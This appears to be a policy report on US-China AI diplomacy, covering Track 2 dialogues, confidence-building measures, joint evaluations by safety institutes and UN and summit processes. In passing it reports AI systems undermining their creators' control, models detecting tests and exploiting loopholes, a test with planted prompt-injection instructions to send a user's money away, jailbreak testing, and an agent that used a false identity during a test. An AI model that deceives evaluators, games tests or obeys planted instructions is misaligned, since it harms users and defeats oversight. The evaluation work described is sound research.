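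Choosing delegates for their goodwill may also waste much of the benefit of meeting. He and colleagues used a separate test to classify their participants as selfish or social. Among people who made their choice before meeting, the selfish ones cooperated much less than the social ones. Among those who had met first, the difference was much smaller or absent, so meeting seems to have changed the selfish people most. Organisers tend to invite people who already favour cooperation, and may achieve less than they would by inviting a hawk who was willing to come.

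Governments also watch their delegates. The volunteers cooperated even though they knew they were on camera, but nobody with power over their careers was going to see the recording. A delegate who expects colleagues to report on him has to speak partly with them in mind. No experiment in Walther's review had participants speaking under instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

An experiment on dialogues themselves would provide stronger evidence, but there are too few dialogues to run one. Suppose that a dialogue raises the chance of some agreement from 20% to 30%, which would be well worth a few hundred thousand dollars. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 290 cases with a dialogue and 290 without. The United States and China have held far fewer dialogues on AI than that, and the cases would not be independent,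 because the same people attend many meetings.

Organisers could still use lotteries inside their dialogues, much as Harvard did with its rooms. If a dialogue covers ten topics, they could draw lots to choose five that get a joint working group between sessions, then check a year later which topics had advanced further. If several dialogues did this for a few years, the results would provide evidence on whether the extra contact gets work done, but not on whether it reduces competition between the two governments.

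## Unofficial AI dialogues: what they produced and what participants report

Nobody has run experiments on AI dialogues, so outsiders depend mostly on reports from the people who attend, organise or fund them. A delegate knows who was in the room, what the other side misunderstood, whether she briefed her government afterwards and whether she changed her own mind. But she doesn't know what her government would have done without the briefing, and she seldom knows what the other delegation told its officials.

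Organisers and funders have to justify the next meeting, so most would call a dialogue useful whether or not it had achieved anything. This makes their praise weak evidence. Founders Pledge, which has funded several dialogues, admits that some claims about past ones are hard to evaluate because of self-promotion.

Such praise needs checking, as Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* illustrates. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice in September 2024. He calls their recommendations the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, but the same series of meetings had produced an agreed list of forbidden kinds of AI six months earlier. He also says the group first met at Bletchley Park, when it first met at Ditchley Park.

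Participants are more believable when they admit something that reflects badly on their dialogue, as several have. Public records also help by showing whether a government adopted a policy after a dialogue recommended it. That timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the government, though someone else may have proposed the policy first.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

Many participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University used to work for their governments. Ryan Hass helped run a state visit by Xi Jinping to the United States. In the dialogue's early years, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, issued a joint statement on AI. The Chinese side now includes Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

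The group's most visible product is its glossary. Founders Pledge thinks that a common understanding of words such as "autonomy" may influence official talks. Chinese participants also take this work seriously. Xiao hosted CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) after the two presidents agreed to resume official talks. Her guests, who included a researcher from the Chinese company Alibaba, discussed shared terminology, whether Track 2 is merely talk, and the idea that dialogue can make policy more predictable. Everyone quoted here has a stake in whether these dialogues work. Anyone can read the glossary and judge it, but it is harder to find out whether negotiators use it.

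Hass said in July 2026 that seven years of meetings had taught him that progress is "very jagged". Some rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly becomes much more productive. This is plausible, since delegates may need several rounds to understand each other's vocabulary. But organisers can also use this explanation to justify any year without results.

Suppose a worthwhile dialogue has a 20% chance of a breakthrough in each round. The chance that it would have produced none is 33% after five rounds but only 4% after 14, the number that Brookings and Tsinghua had held by June 2026. A funder should therefore be patient for two or three years and much less patient after seven, provided that someone wrote down at the start what would count as a breakthrough.

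Neither Hass nor his colleague David Edelman claims that the dialogue has made the two governments trust each other. Edelman said it continues because both countries fear that terrorists or other non-state groups will use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. He also thought it significant that people in Beijing now concede that the technology is moving faster than their government can. This admission is unflattering, so it is better evidence of what they think than a friendly statement would be.

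Edelman told Brookings listeners that a Track 2 dialogue can never claim more access than official diplomats have, and that he hopes it contributes better ideas. When he and Hass discussed the presidents' decision to resume official talks, neither credited their own dialogue.

### The INHR-CACDA talks

INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run another series of talks between Americans and Chinese. Founders Pledge gave €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. Founders Pledge also identifies the anonymous former official who spoke to DefenseScoop about the 2024 meeting in Thailand as a participant, so the Thailand meeting was probably part of this series.

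The former official described an exercise in which delegates played two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The country that fired says nobody intended this and the algorithm made a mistake. The delegates soon recognised that nobody would believe this explanation in a relationship as tense as the real one. A country could show that the death was an accident only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and on letting others understand its systems.

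According to the former official, this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now accepted that they would have to discuss details. This is an American's account of what Chinese delegates learned, and they may instead have arrived with permission to discuss details and waited for a good moment.

The group then worked on standards for testing military AI. Neither country would let the other's investigators lead an inquiry into a military accident, so the delegates looked for rules that each could apply to itself. After an accident, each country would have to convince its rival that it had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the problem. Such rules could prevent a war over a malfunction without limiting either country's weapons, which makes them easier to accept than most arms control.

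The talks were not always friendly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans were appalled at the implied 25% risk of an accident, and he asked whether an accident would mean one dead American. The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking. This exchange makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible, because an organiser inventing a success story would have left it out.

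By 2024 the group was planning to discuss the use of AI in making chemical and biological weapons next. Neither of the Americans who spoke to DefenseScoop claimed that either country's armed forces had agreed to follow the standards.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have the most famous participants of any unofficial AI dialogue. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series.

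Each meeting has ended with a signed statement, and IDAIS publishes the first four statements. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an announcement by Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI |
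| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for AI safety authorities, proof of safety from developers, and large independent research funds |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that other countries can verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start |
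| London, April 2026 | Joint action against the spread of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Under the scheme the scientists described in Venice, governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below these thresholds. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm, as engineers already do in other dangerous industries. The government could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release.

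An international body would bring national authorities together and could eventually make access to markets depend on compliance. Separate funds would pay for safety research and for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. Such checks would ease the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The scientists wanted these funds to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

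Governments and companies have done little of this in the form the scientists proposed. The Beijing red lines are the clearest test, because they name abilities that no AI should have. Sixteen months later, the scientists in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems had already shown they could and would undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In London they warned that groups with little technical skill might gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year. By the scientists' own account, then, developers had not kept to the red lines on deception and cyberattacks.

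The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, has not become law either. In September 2026, experts were still urging governments to adopt one in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The proposed international body had not been created by October, when Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems* (2026) reported another appeal for one.

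Companies did adopt something like the early-warning thresholds, but this is poor evidence of the dialogues' influence because the Venice signatories wrote that they were building on companies' existing voluntary policies. Incident reporting is a more plausible example of influence. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an American and Chinese proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice scientists had recommended incident reporting two years earlier, but so had many others, and officials who know about Cold War hotlines could easily have thought of it themselves.

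IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines when the scientists presented them in Beijing. But hosts can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and the report comes from the organisers. IDAIS also describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but mentions none with senior American officials at any of the first four dialogues. If that reflects the scientists' access, the series is better placed to influence China than to influence the United States, and restraint by one side alone would probably not last.

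The statements may still do some good by correcting a common belief among Americans that nobody in China cares about losing control of AI. Yao and other leading Chinese scientists keep signing them. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice. Their signatures did not commit their companies to anything, but they show that some people who build AI in both countries share the concern.

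### A consensus in Beijing

In October 2025 a broader group met in Beijing for four days to discuss chips, wireless networks and AI. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans, and Xu Lin, chairman of the China-U.S. Green Fund, led the Chinese. Their recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025).

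The most striking proposal was that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This norm would reduce the danger that a country sabotages a rival's AI out of fear, or mistakes a malfunction for sabotage. But it would be hard to enforce, because attackers can hide who they are, and either government might want to remain free to launch such attacks.

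Other proposals were more modest. The delegates wanted official talks about "interoperable" testing methods, which would let each country keep its own safety standards but understand the other's results. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory might run the same test of whether a model helps people make a virus, but set different thresholds for an acceptable score. The delegates thought this more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.

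The delegates also proposed that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a dialogue about losing control of AI, shielded from disputes between the two governments. None of the 24 people on the delegate lists worked for a leading AI developer, although the lists included an insurance executive, investors and chip specialists. The delegates recognized this gap and recommended bringing in AI companies.

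Seven months after the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI, as the delegates had hoped. The two presidents had met in South Korea on the dialogue's final day and were already improving relations, so they may well have agreed to this without any advice. The delegates had also suggested pilot projects with Chinese robotics firms in American factories, but the United States has since restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots.

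The delegates also agreed that Track 2 had become "even more indispensable" and recommended at least as much of it. They may be right, given how little official contact there was at the time. But people who had just spent four days at such a meeting were likely to reach that conclusion whether or not it was true.

### Six measures from a workshop

Some of the most practical proposals came from a meeting without any named Chinese authors. In 2023 OpenAI and a research centre at Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures, the limited steps that rivals take to avoid misreading each other. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the results. The authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, universities and Western think tanks, and some participants chose to remain anonymous. They proposed six measures:

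- Crisis hotlines would let a government ask a rival directly about an alarming event before reacting to it.
- Incident sharing would spread news of AI failures, so that others could avoid them and would be less likely to take one for an attack.
- Model, transparency and system cards are documents in which developers describe what a model can do, how they tested it and where it fails.
- Content provenance and watermarks show where a picture or recording came from. An official could use them to check whether a video of a foreign leader announcing an attack was genuine.
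- Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises would have experts from different organisations look for weaknesses in a model together, or act out a crisis.
- Dataset and evaluation sharing would let developers use one another's tests for dangerous behaviour.

The main argument for these measures is that they are flexible. They don't bind anyone, so a government can try one without risking its reputation on a treaty, and can change or drop it as the technology changes. They can also start small and become formal rules later. But because they aren't binding, a government can also abandon them in a crisis, when it would need them most.

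Several of the measures describe what developers were already doing. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, five months before the proceedings appeared, and had put some of its tests online. Adobe had released free tools for tracing the origin of images in 2022. The workshop therefore deserves little credit for those practices, though it may have helped governments see how these could be useful in foreign policy.

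Joint testing has proved harder. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies struggle to settle such terms, an American and a Chinese company will struggle more, because their governments would worry about what each side learned.

The proposals for a hotline and incident sharing came closest to government policy in September 2026, when the two countries discussed an alert system. This is a rare case in which a measure from an unofficial list resembles something both governments said they wanted. The alert system matches proposals by at least two groups, so officials are more likely to have come across the idea, but it is harder to tell which group influenced them.

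### How a meeting works and what it costs

Most of the money for a dialogue goes on travel, rooms and food. Founders Pledge usually sees a session cost $100,000 to $300,000, which covers about a week of hotel and conference rooms and briefings before and after. At that price, 14 rounds like those between Brookings and Tsinghua would cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million, or less if some took place online.

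Founders Pledge defends good hotels, business-class flights and subsidised drinks because influential people may not come without them. Nearly everyone it interviewed said that meeting in person matters for trust, and many spoke of "real progress" happening "at the bar". The people giving this advice benefit from the perks, but the advice has a sensible basis. Formal sessions are easy to monitor, and a delegate may have to state the official position there so that colleagues can report it. During a walk or a drink, he can say what he thinks is negotiable, and both people can choose what to report.

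Video calls have no equivalent of that walk, because everyone hears everything, the call may be recorded, and it ends when the agenda does. These limits explain the organisers' preference for meeting in person better than the laboratory evidence does, since volunteers in those experiments often cooperated as well by video as in person.

Private conversation is useful for what practitioners call trial balloons. Suppose American officials want to know whether China would discuss keeping AI out of systems that warn of a nuclear attack. If a diplomat asks and China refuses, the refusal becomes an official position that is awkward to reverse. If a retired general asks over dinner, the Chinese guest beside him can change the subject without creating an official position. The guest might also suggest different wording, which the general can take back to Washington.

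Good facilitators can also help. In *International AI safety dialogues*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) retell a case from Peter Jones, who has run many Track 2 meetings. Two delegations were deadlocked because each thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's orderly, and so expected the other to move first. The talks resumed after Jones pointed out that both sides believed this. Guest and colleagues also suggest small working groups of people with the same profession, since Indian and Pakistani submariners, for instance, may understand each other better than their full delegations do.

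The guide's advice is sensible but rests on thin evidence. It draws on Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, a series of workshops on AI ethics, and handbooks written mainly about violent conflicts. It acknowledges that its authors had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Some of its recommendations may also conflict. It recommends inviting people who want to solve the problem and will follow the rules, but also people with varied views of the rival country. A hawk who follows the rules would meet both conditions, but organisers would need to find one willing to attend.

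After the meetings, the delegates brief their governments. Founders Pledge advises against paying for dialogues that lack this connection to government. It also hopes that meetings will push delegates to do more work at home. If one side keeps arriving with long research reports on the misuse of AI and the other arrives with nothing, the second may be embarrassed into starting its own research, a real change that would not require any agreement between governments.

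### Leaks, spying and false claims

AI researchers who meet to discuss safety may tell each other how to build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues fear that employers may stop letting their staff attend, that the most advanced AI may improve faster than safety research, and that more groups may learn to build dangerous models. They propose setting rules against sharing technical details, inviting people who can be relied on to follow them, and discussing concepts more than methods. Organisers could also leave out people who work on the most advanced systems unless they are essential to the meeting.

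According to the guide, dialogues add little to this danger because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. This is probably true of ordinary research, but it may be less true of commercial secrets, which an engineer could let slip in conversation but would not publish.

Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing safety work because they see research on safety and performance as separate. Guest and colleagues find the two closely linked. Each view fits some cases. Testing whether a model will help a terrorist reveals little about how to build the model, but reinforcement learning from human feedback advances both safety and performance.

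IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* lists subjects that should be fairly safe to discuss, including lessons from regulation, possible red lines, ways to keep AI systems safe when they interact, and methods for noticing when a system behaves strangely. The list is meant to keep the dialogues from spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous AI or revealing how advanced a country's AI already is.

Avoiding the second harm conflicts with advocates' aim of making each side's capabilities more transparent, because a delegate who follows this list will reveal as little about them as possible. In the race models, revealing little may be better, since knowing that a rival is close can make a race more reckless. But such a dialogue cannot do much to expose a country that is breaking an agreement.

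Some Americans want talks because of what they might learn. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to send delegates who know little. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. These intelligence collectors carry messages home quickly, but their presence makes the other participants more careful.

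A delegation may also exaggerate its country's AI capabilities or make a reassuring promise it has no power to keep. In unofficial nuclear talks, Chinese delegates told Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge says nobody should take that statement at face value. It recommends "hotwashing", in which organisers question delegates after a meeting about what they heard and whether they have reason to believe it. Organisers can also ask for evidence during the meeting and tell governments which claims were unsupported.

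Many delegates repeat the official line and so say nothing new. Guest and colleagues hope that confidentiality, social events and technical subjects will get them to speak more freely. They recommend the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule keeps newspapers from naming a Chinese delegate, but it does not protect him if a member of his own delegation reports his remarks to the ministry.

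Warnings about powerful AI can also backfire. Guest and colleagues have repeatedly seen people respond by wanting their own group to develop it faster. They advise facilitators to keep to safety and spend little time on military uses. That would rule out much of what the Brookings-Tsinghua and INHR-CACDA groups do, since they meet because of the military danger. But a warning that a weapon may misfire is less likely to make people want it than a warning that AI may become all-powerful.

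Participants can lose influence at home as well. Guest and colleagues note that President Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. The Logan Act of 1799 also criminalises some unauthorised negotiations by American citizens. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers make clear that guests speak only for themselves and invite people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private summit with a rival. Finding guests from other countries is difficult because, of the ten countries that produced the most AI research in data from 2022, only India was neither the United States, China nor a clear American ally.

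### A small circle

The same people and funders are involved in several of these dialogues. Founders Pledge has helped fund the Brookings-Tsinghua and INHR-CACDA talks and recommends donations to FAR.AI, an umbrella organisation for IDAIS. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide to running safety dialogues, co-founded the Safe AI Forum. Fu Ying, who made the joint statement with Brookings's president, has signed three IDAIS statements. Xiao Qian takes part in the dialogue with Brookings and was on the Chinese delegation in October 2025. Robert Trager, who helped design the race model that includes luck, signed two IDAIS statements and contributed to the 2023 workshop.

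It makes sense for the same people to attend several dialogues, because few people understand AI, China and diplomacy, and those who meet repeatedly can carry ideas from one group to another. But this overlap makes agreement between dialogues weaker evidence than it looks. If three dialogues recommend red lines, they may all reflect one group's opinion. Founders Pledge suggests comparing what delegates say in different dialogues to catch false claims, but this also works less well if the delegates are the same people.

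A small group may also overlook objections that governments will raise later. Many AI researchers doubt that catastrophe is likely, and many security officials think that falling behind China is the greater danger. Founders Pledge warns funders against promoting only the loudest experts and wants more conservatives among the American guests. Including them would make it harder to agree on joint statements, but they could warn the others which proposals a sceptical administration would reject before the group began drafting them.

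## Official expert networks: safety institutes, scientific panels and summits

A government can ignore the advice of an unofficial dialogue without explaining why. Since 2023 governments have also set up official AI networks, for which they nominate the experts, pay the staff or sign the declarations, so they ought to find these harder to ignore. The official networks are also easier to study, because they publish their members, votes and test results. These records show that the United States and China seldom take a full part in the same network.

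### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 people write it under Yoshua Bengio, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to companies, civil society groups, senior scientists and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of the panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

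The panel can criticise the text but cannot block it, because the writers have full discretion. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line. A government can therefore weaken a sentence it dislikes, but the approved sentence is awkward to disown later. Bengio's writers don't need this approval, so they can be blunter, but governments can also dismiss what they write more easily.

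The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Members of an epistemic community, as Haas's contributors defined it, share a policy project, so the people who produced the report do not quite form one. The lack of recommendations probably made it easier for China and Western countries to nominate experts to the same panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the first IDAIS meeting, are among the report's senior advisers. The 18 companies that reviewed a draft include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

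The 2026 edition leaves out bias, copyright, privacy and environmental damage to concentrate on dangers from the most capable models. It adds more specific scenarios and forecasts, based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. If the United States and China ever tested each other's models under a future agreement, each could suspect that the other's had behaved well only because it had detected the test.

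The United States is missing from the second edition's list of nominating countries, although its Department of Commerce appeared in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. They may have objected to the content, or they may have been avoiding international commitments, since the administration left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization at about the same time. Their absence did little to weaken the report as a scientific document, but it made the report less useful as a common starting point for negotiations, because most of the leading developers are American.

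Some people who work on AI policy think the report has nevertheless affected the law in both countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private forum held that July. Participants said that the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking those risks. They also said that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, draw on the report and a study by the state.

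This is the best evidence that any official network has influenced policy in the two rival countries, but it isn't strong. The speakers are anonymous, and a Chinese official could have arrived at such broad categories independently. Chinese experts also advised on the report, so some of the influence may run the other way. Still, two governments that sort dangers into the same categories can agree on an agenda more easily, which would make negotiation a little more predictable. California's rules could matter more directly, because many of the companies that build the most advanced models are based there.

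### Safety institutes and their joint tests

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, at the time of the Bletchley summit. A year later, in November 2024, the institutes formed an international network and held their first conference in San Francisco. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

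In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the group's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the British AI Security Institute's account of the meeting, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science of testing. Its members agree, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for and how uncertain its results are, but they have not settled how much evaluators should publish.

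The network usually meets alongside larger AI events. In Seoul in July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States as a member at that time. The guidance doesn't oblige any member to test a model or delay its release.

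The members have also tested models together. In a November 2024 pilot, they ran a model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how differences in method affected the results.

In their second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Singapore's institute led the work and ran 699 prompts through two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts tested whether the models would help with violent or non-violent crime, breach privacy or violate copyright, and whether they could be jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safeguards). The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili,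 though some translations were incomplete. Another AI model graded the answers, as did people who knew each language.

Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, by up to about 10 to 15%, and weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then partly answered it. Human graders were still needed, especially for answers like these.

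The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, models able to use tools such as email to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led another, on cyberattacks. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

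The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The graders also failed an agent for refusing an innocent task, and sometimes for being unable to use its tools, so not every failure was unsafe behaviour. Singapore ran each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

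Seah and colleagues focused more on whether the testing method worked, and its weaknesses would matter a great deal between rival states. The two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. If two governments agreed to forbid the release of any agent that failed more than 10% of such tasks, they could use these graders in good faith and still reach different verdicts on the same agent.

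Some agents also realised they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly. Its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to what it would do for a real fraudster.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models themselves. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the published records never show Kenya or Canada running a model. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether the two countries chose this role. They found that the United States did not take part in the third exercise, and they could find no later exercise.

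This division of labour mainly raises questions of fairness among friendly countries, but between rivals it would determine whether anyone believed the results. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept that an American model was safe based only on American tests, and would want to run the tests themselves or watch them closely. The network's work shows how ten governments can share testing, but it doesn't show how a government could convince a rival to trust its results.

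### A network without China

China did not join the network at its founding. In a China Daily commentary that month, *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024) objected to excluding Beijing from the bodies that set global norms. In February 2025, around the Paris summit, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the launch as a bid to be included in international discussions.

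If DigiChina is right, being excluded from the network helped prompt China to create the association, since a country with no institute could hardly complain about being excluded. But the Chinese government may have wanted such a body anyway. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and international coordination. The association met foreign counterparts at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to its gaining influence. A year later, the network still had the same ten members.

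The network's members are all friendly states, so it still cannot show whether contact restrains rivals. No one from Beijing took part even in the Mandarin tests, which Singapore ran and Australia repeated.

Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contain information that could help an attacker. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold such material. Ten friendly governments may well share some of it privately, but they would probably share less if China were admitted. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections, where whatever reassures a rival may also help it.

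The network could still affect China through what it publishes. Moonshot and the prompts from the second exercise are freely available, so Chinese laboratories can use them. But the United States and China may develop separate ways of testing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, and participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the two countries might split over standards for agents. Each government could then publish honest results that the other could not interpret.

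### The UN scientific panel

The UN has the opposite problem because it includes nearly every country. In August 2025, General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted the panel to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming.

The 40 members of the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel serve in a personal capacity for three years from 12 February 2026. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States insisted on a vote. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

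The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said that the UN should not try to regulate these technologies, because they would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Advocates of international networks give the same competition as the reason such networks are needed.

Other governments worried about who was on the panel. Although members serve in a personal capacity, Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted it to concentrate on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

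The panel, led by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most governments that approved the panel therefore have little advanced AI of their own to restrain.

The panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. At that rate, an estimate of the size of task agents can handle will be three to eight times too low after a year. Governments can use a yearly report to decide which dangers to take seriously, but it is too infrequent to show how far ahead a rival is.

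Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Participants in the July forum saw different international meetings converging on the same dangers, partly because the UN report and the International AI Safety Report list many of the same ones. But Bengio leads one of those reports and co-chairs the other, so some of this convergence comes from his role in both. Neither Tanner and colleagues nor the people they heard from named a government that had changed its policy because of the UN report, which was then only a few weeks old.

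### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN presented the panel's findings at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States had voted against the panel but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

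The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, because a government without large data centres or many AI engineers can do little about how American and Chinese companies train their models, but it can ask for computers, training and affordable access.

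These priorities make the Dialogue more useful to poorer countries than to anyone trying to slow a race between the two richest AI powers. Several participants in the July forum thought it had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape international AI policy, while others found the discussion abstract.

The EU's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), warned against a "race to the bottom", in which states pursue technological advances at any cost. But it proposed to measure the Dialogue's success by how much it clarified the issues and whether participants showed that they were willing to keep working together. Almost any polite meeting would meet that standard. The co-chairs' summary identified four areas of emerging agreement, including two that few governments would have disputed before the meeting: that AI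 promises great benefits but has wide-ranging implications, and that countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. However, its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's members will serve until 2029. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, governments will have no regular meeting to discuss the panel's later reports.

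### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley in 2023, Britain persuaded both the United States and China, along with the EU, India and others, to sign the same declaration. The Carnegie Endowment called this a major diplomatic achievement. The declaration emphasised dangers from the most advanced AI, including misuse and loss of control.

Agreement was harder to reach at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to The Wire, 61 countries, including China, supported the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

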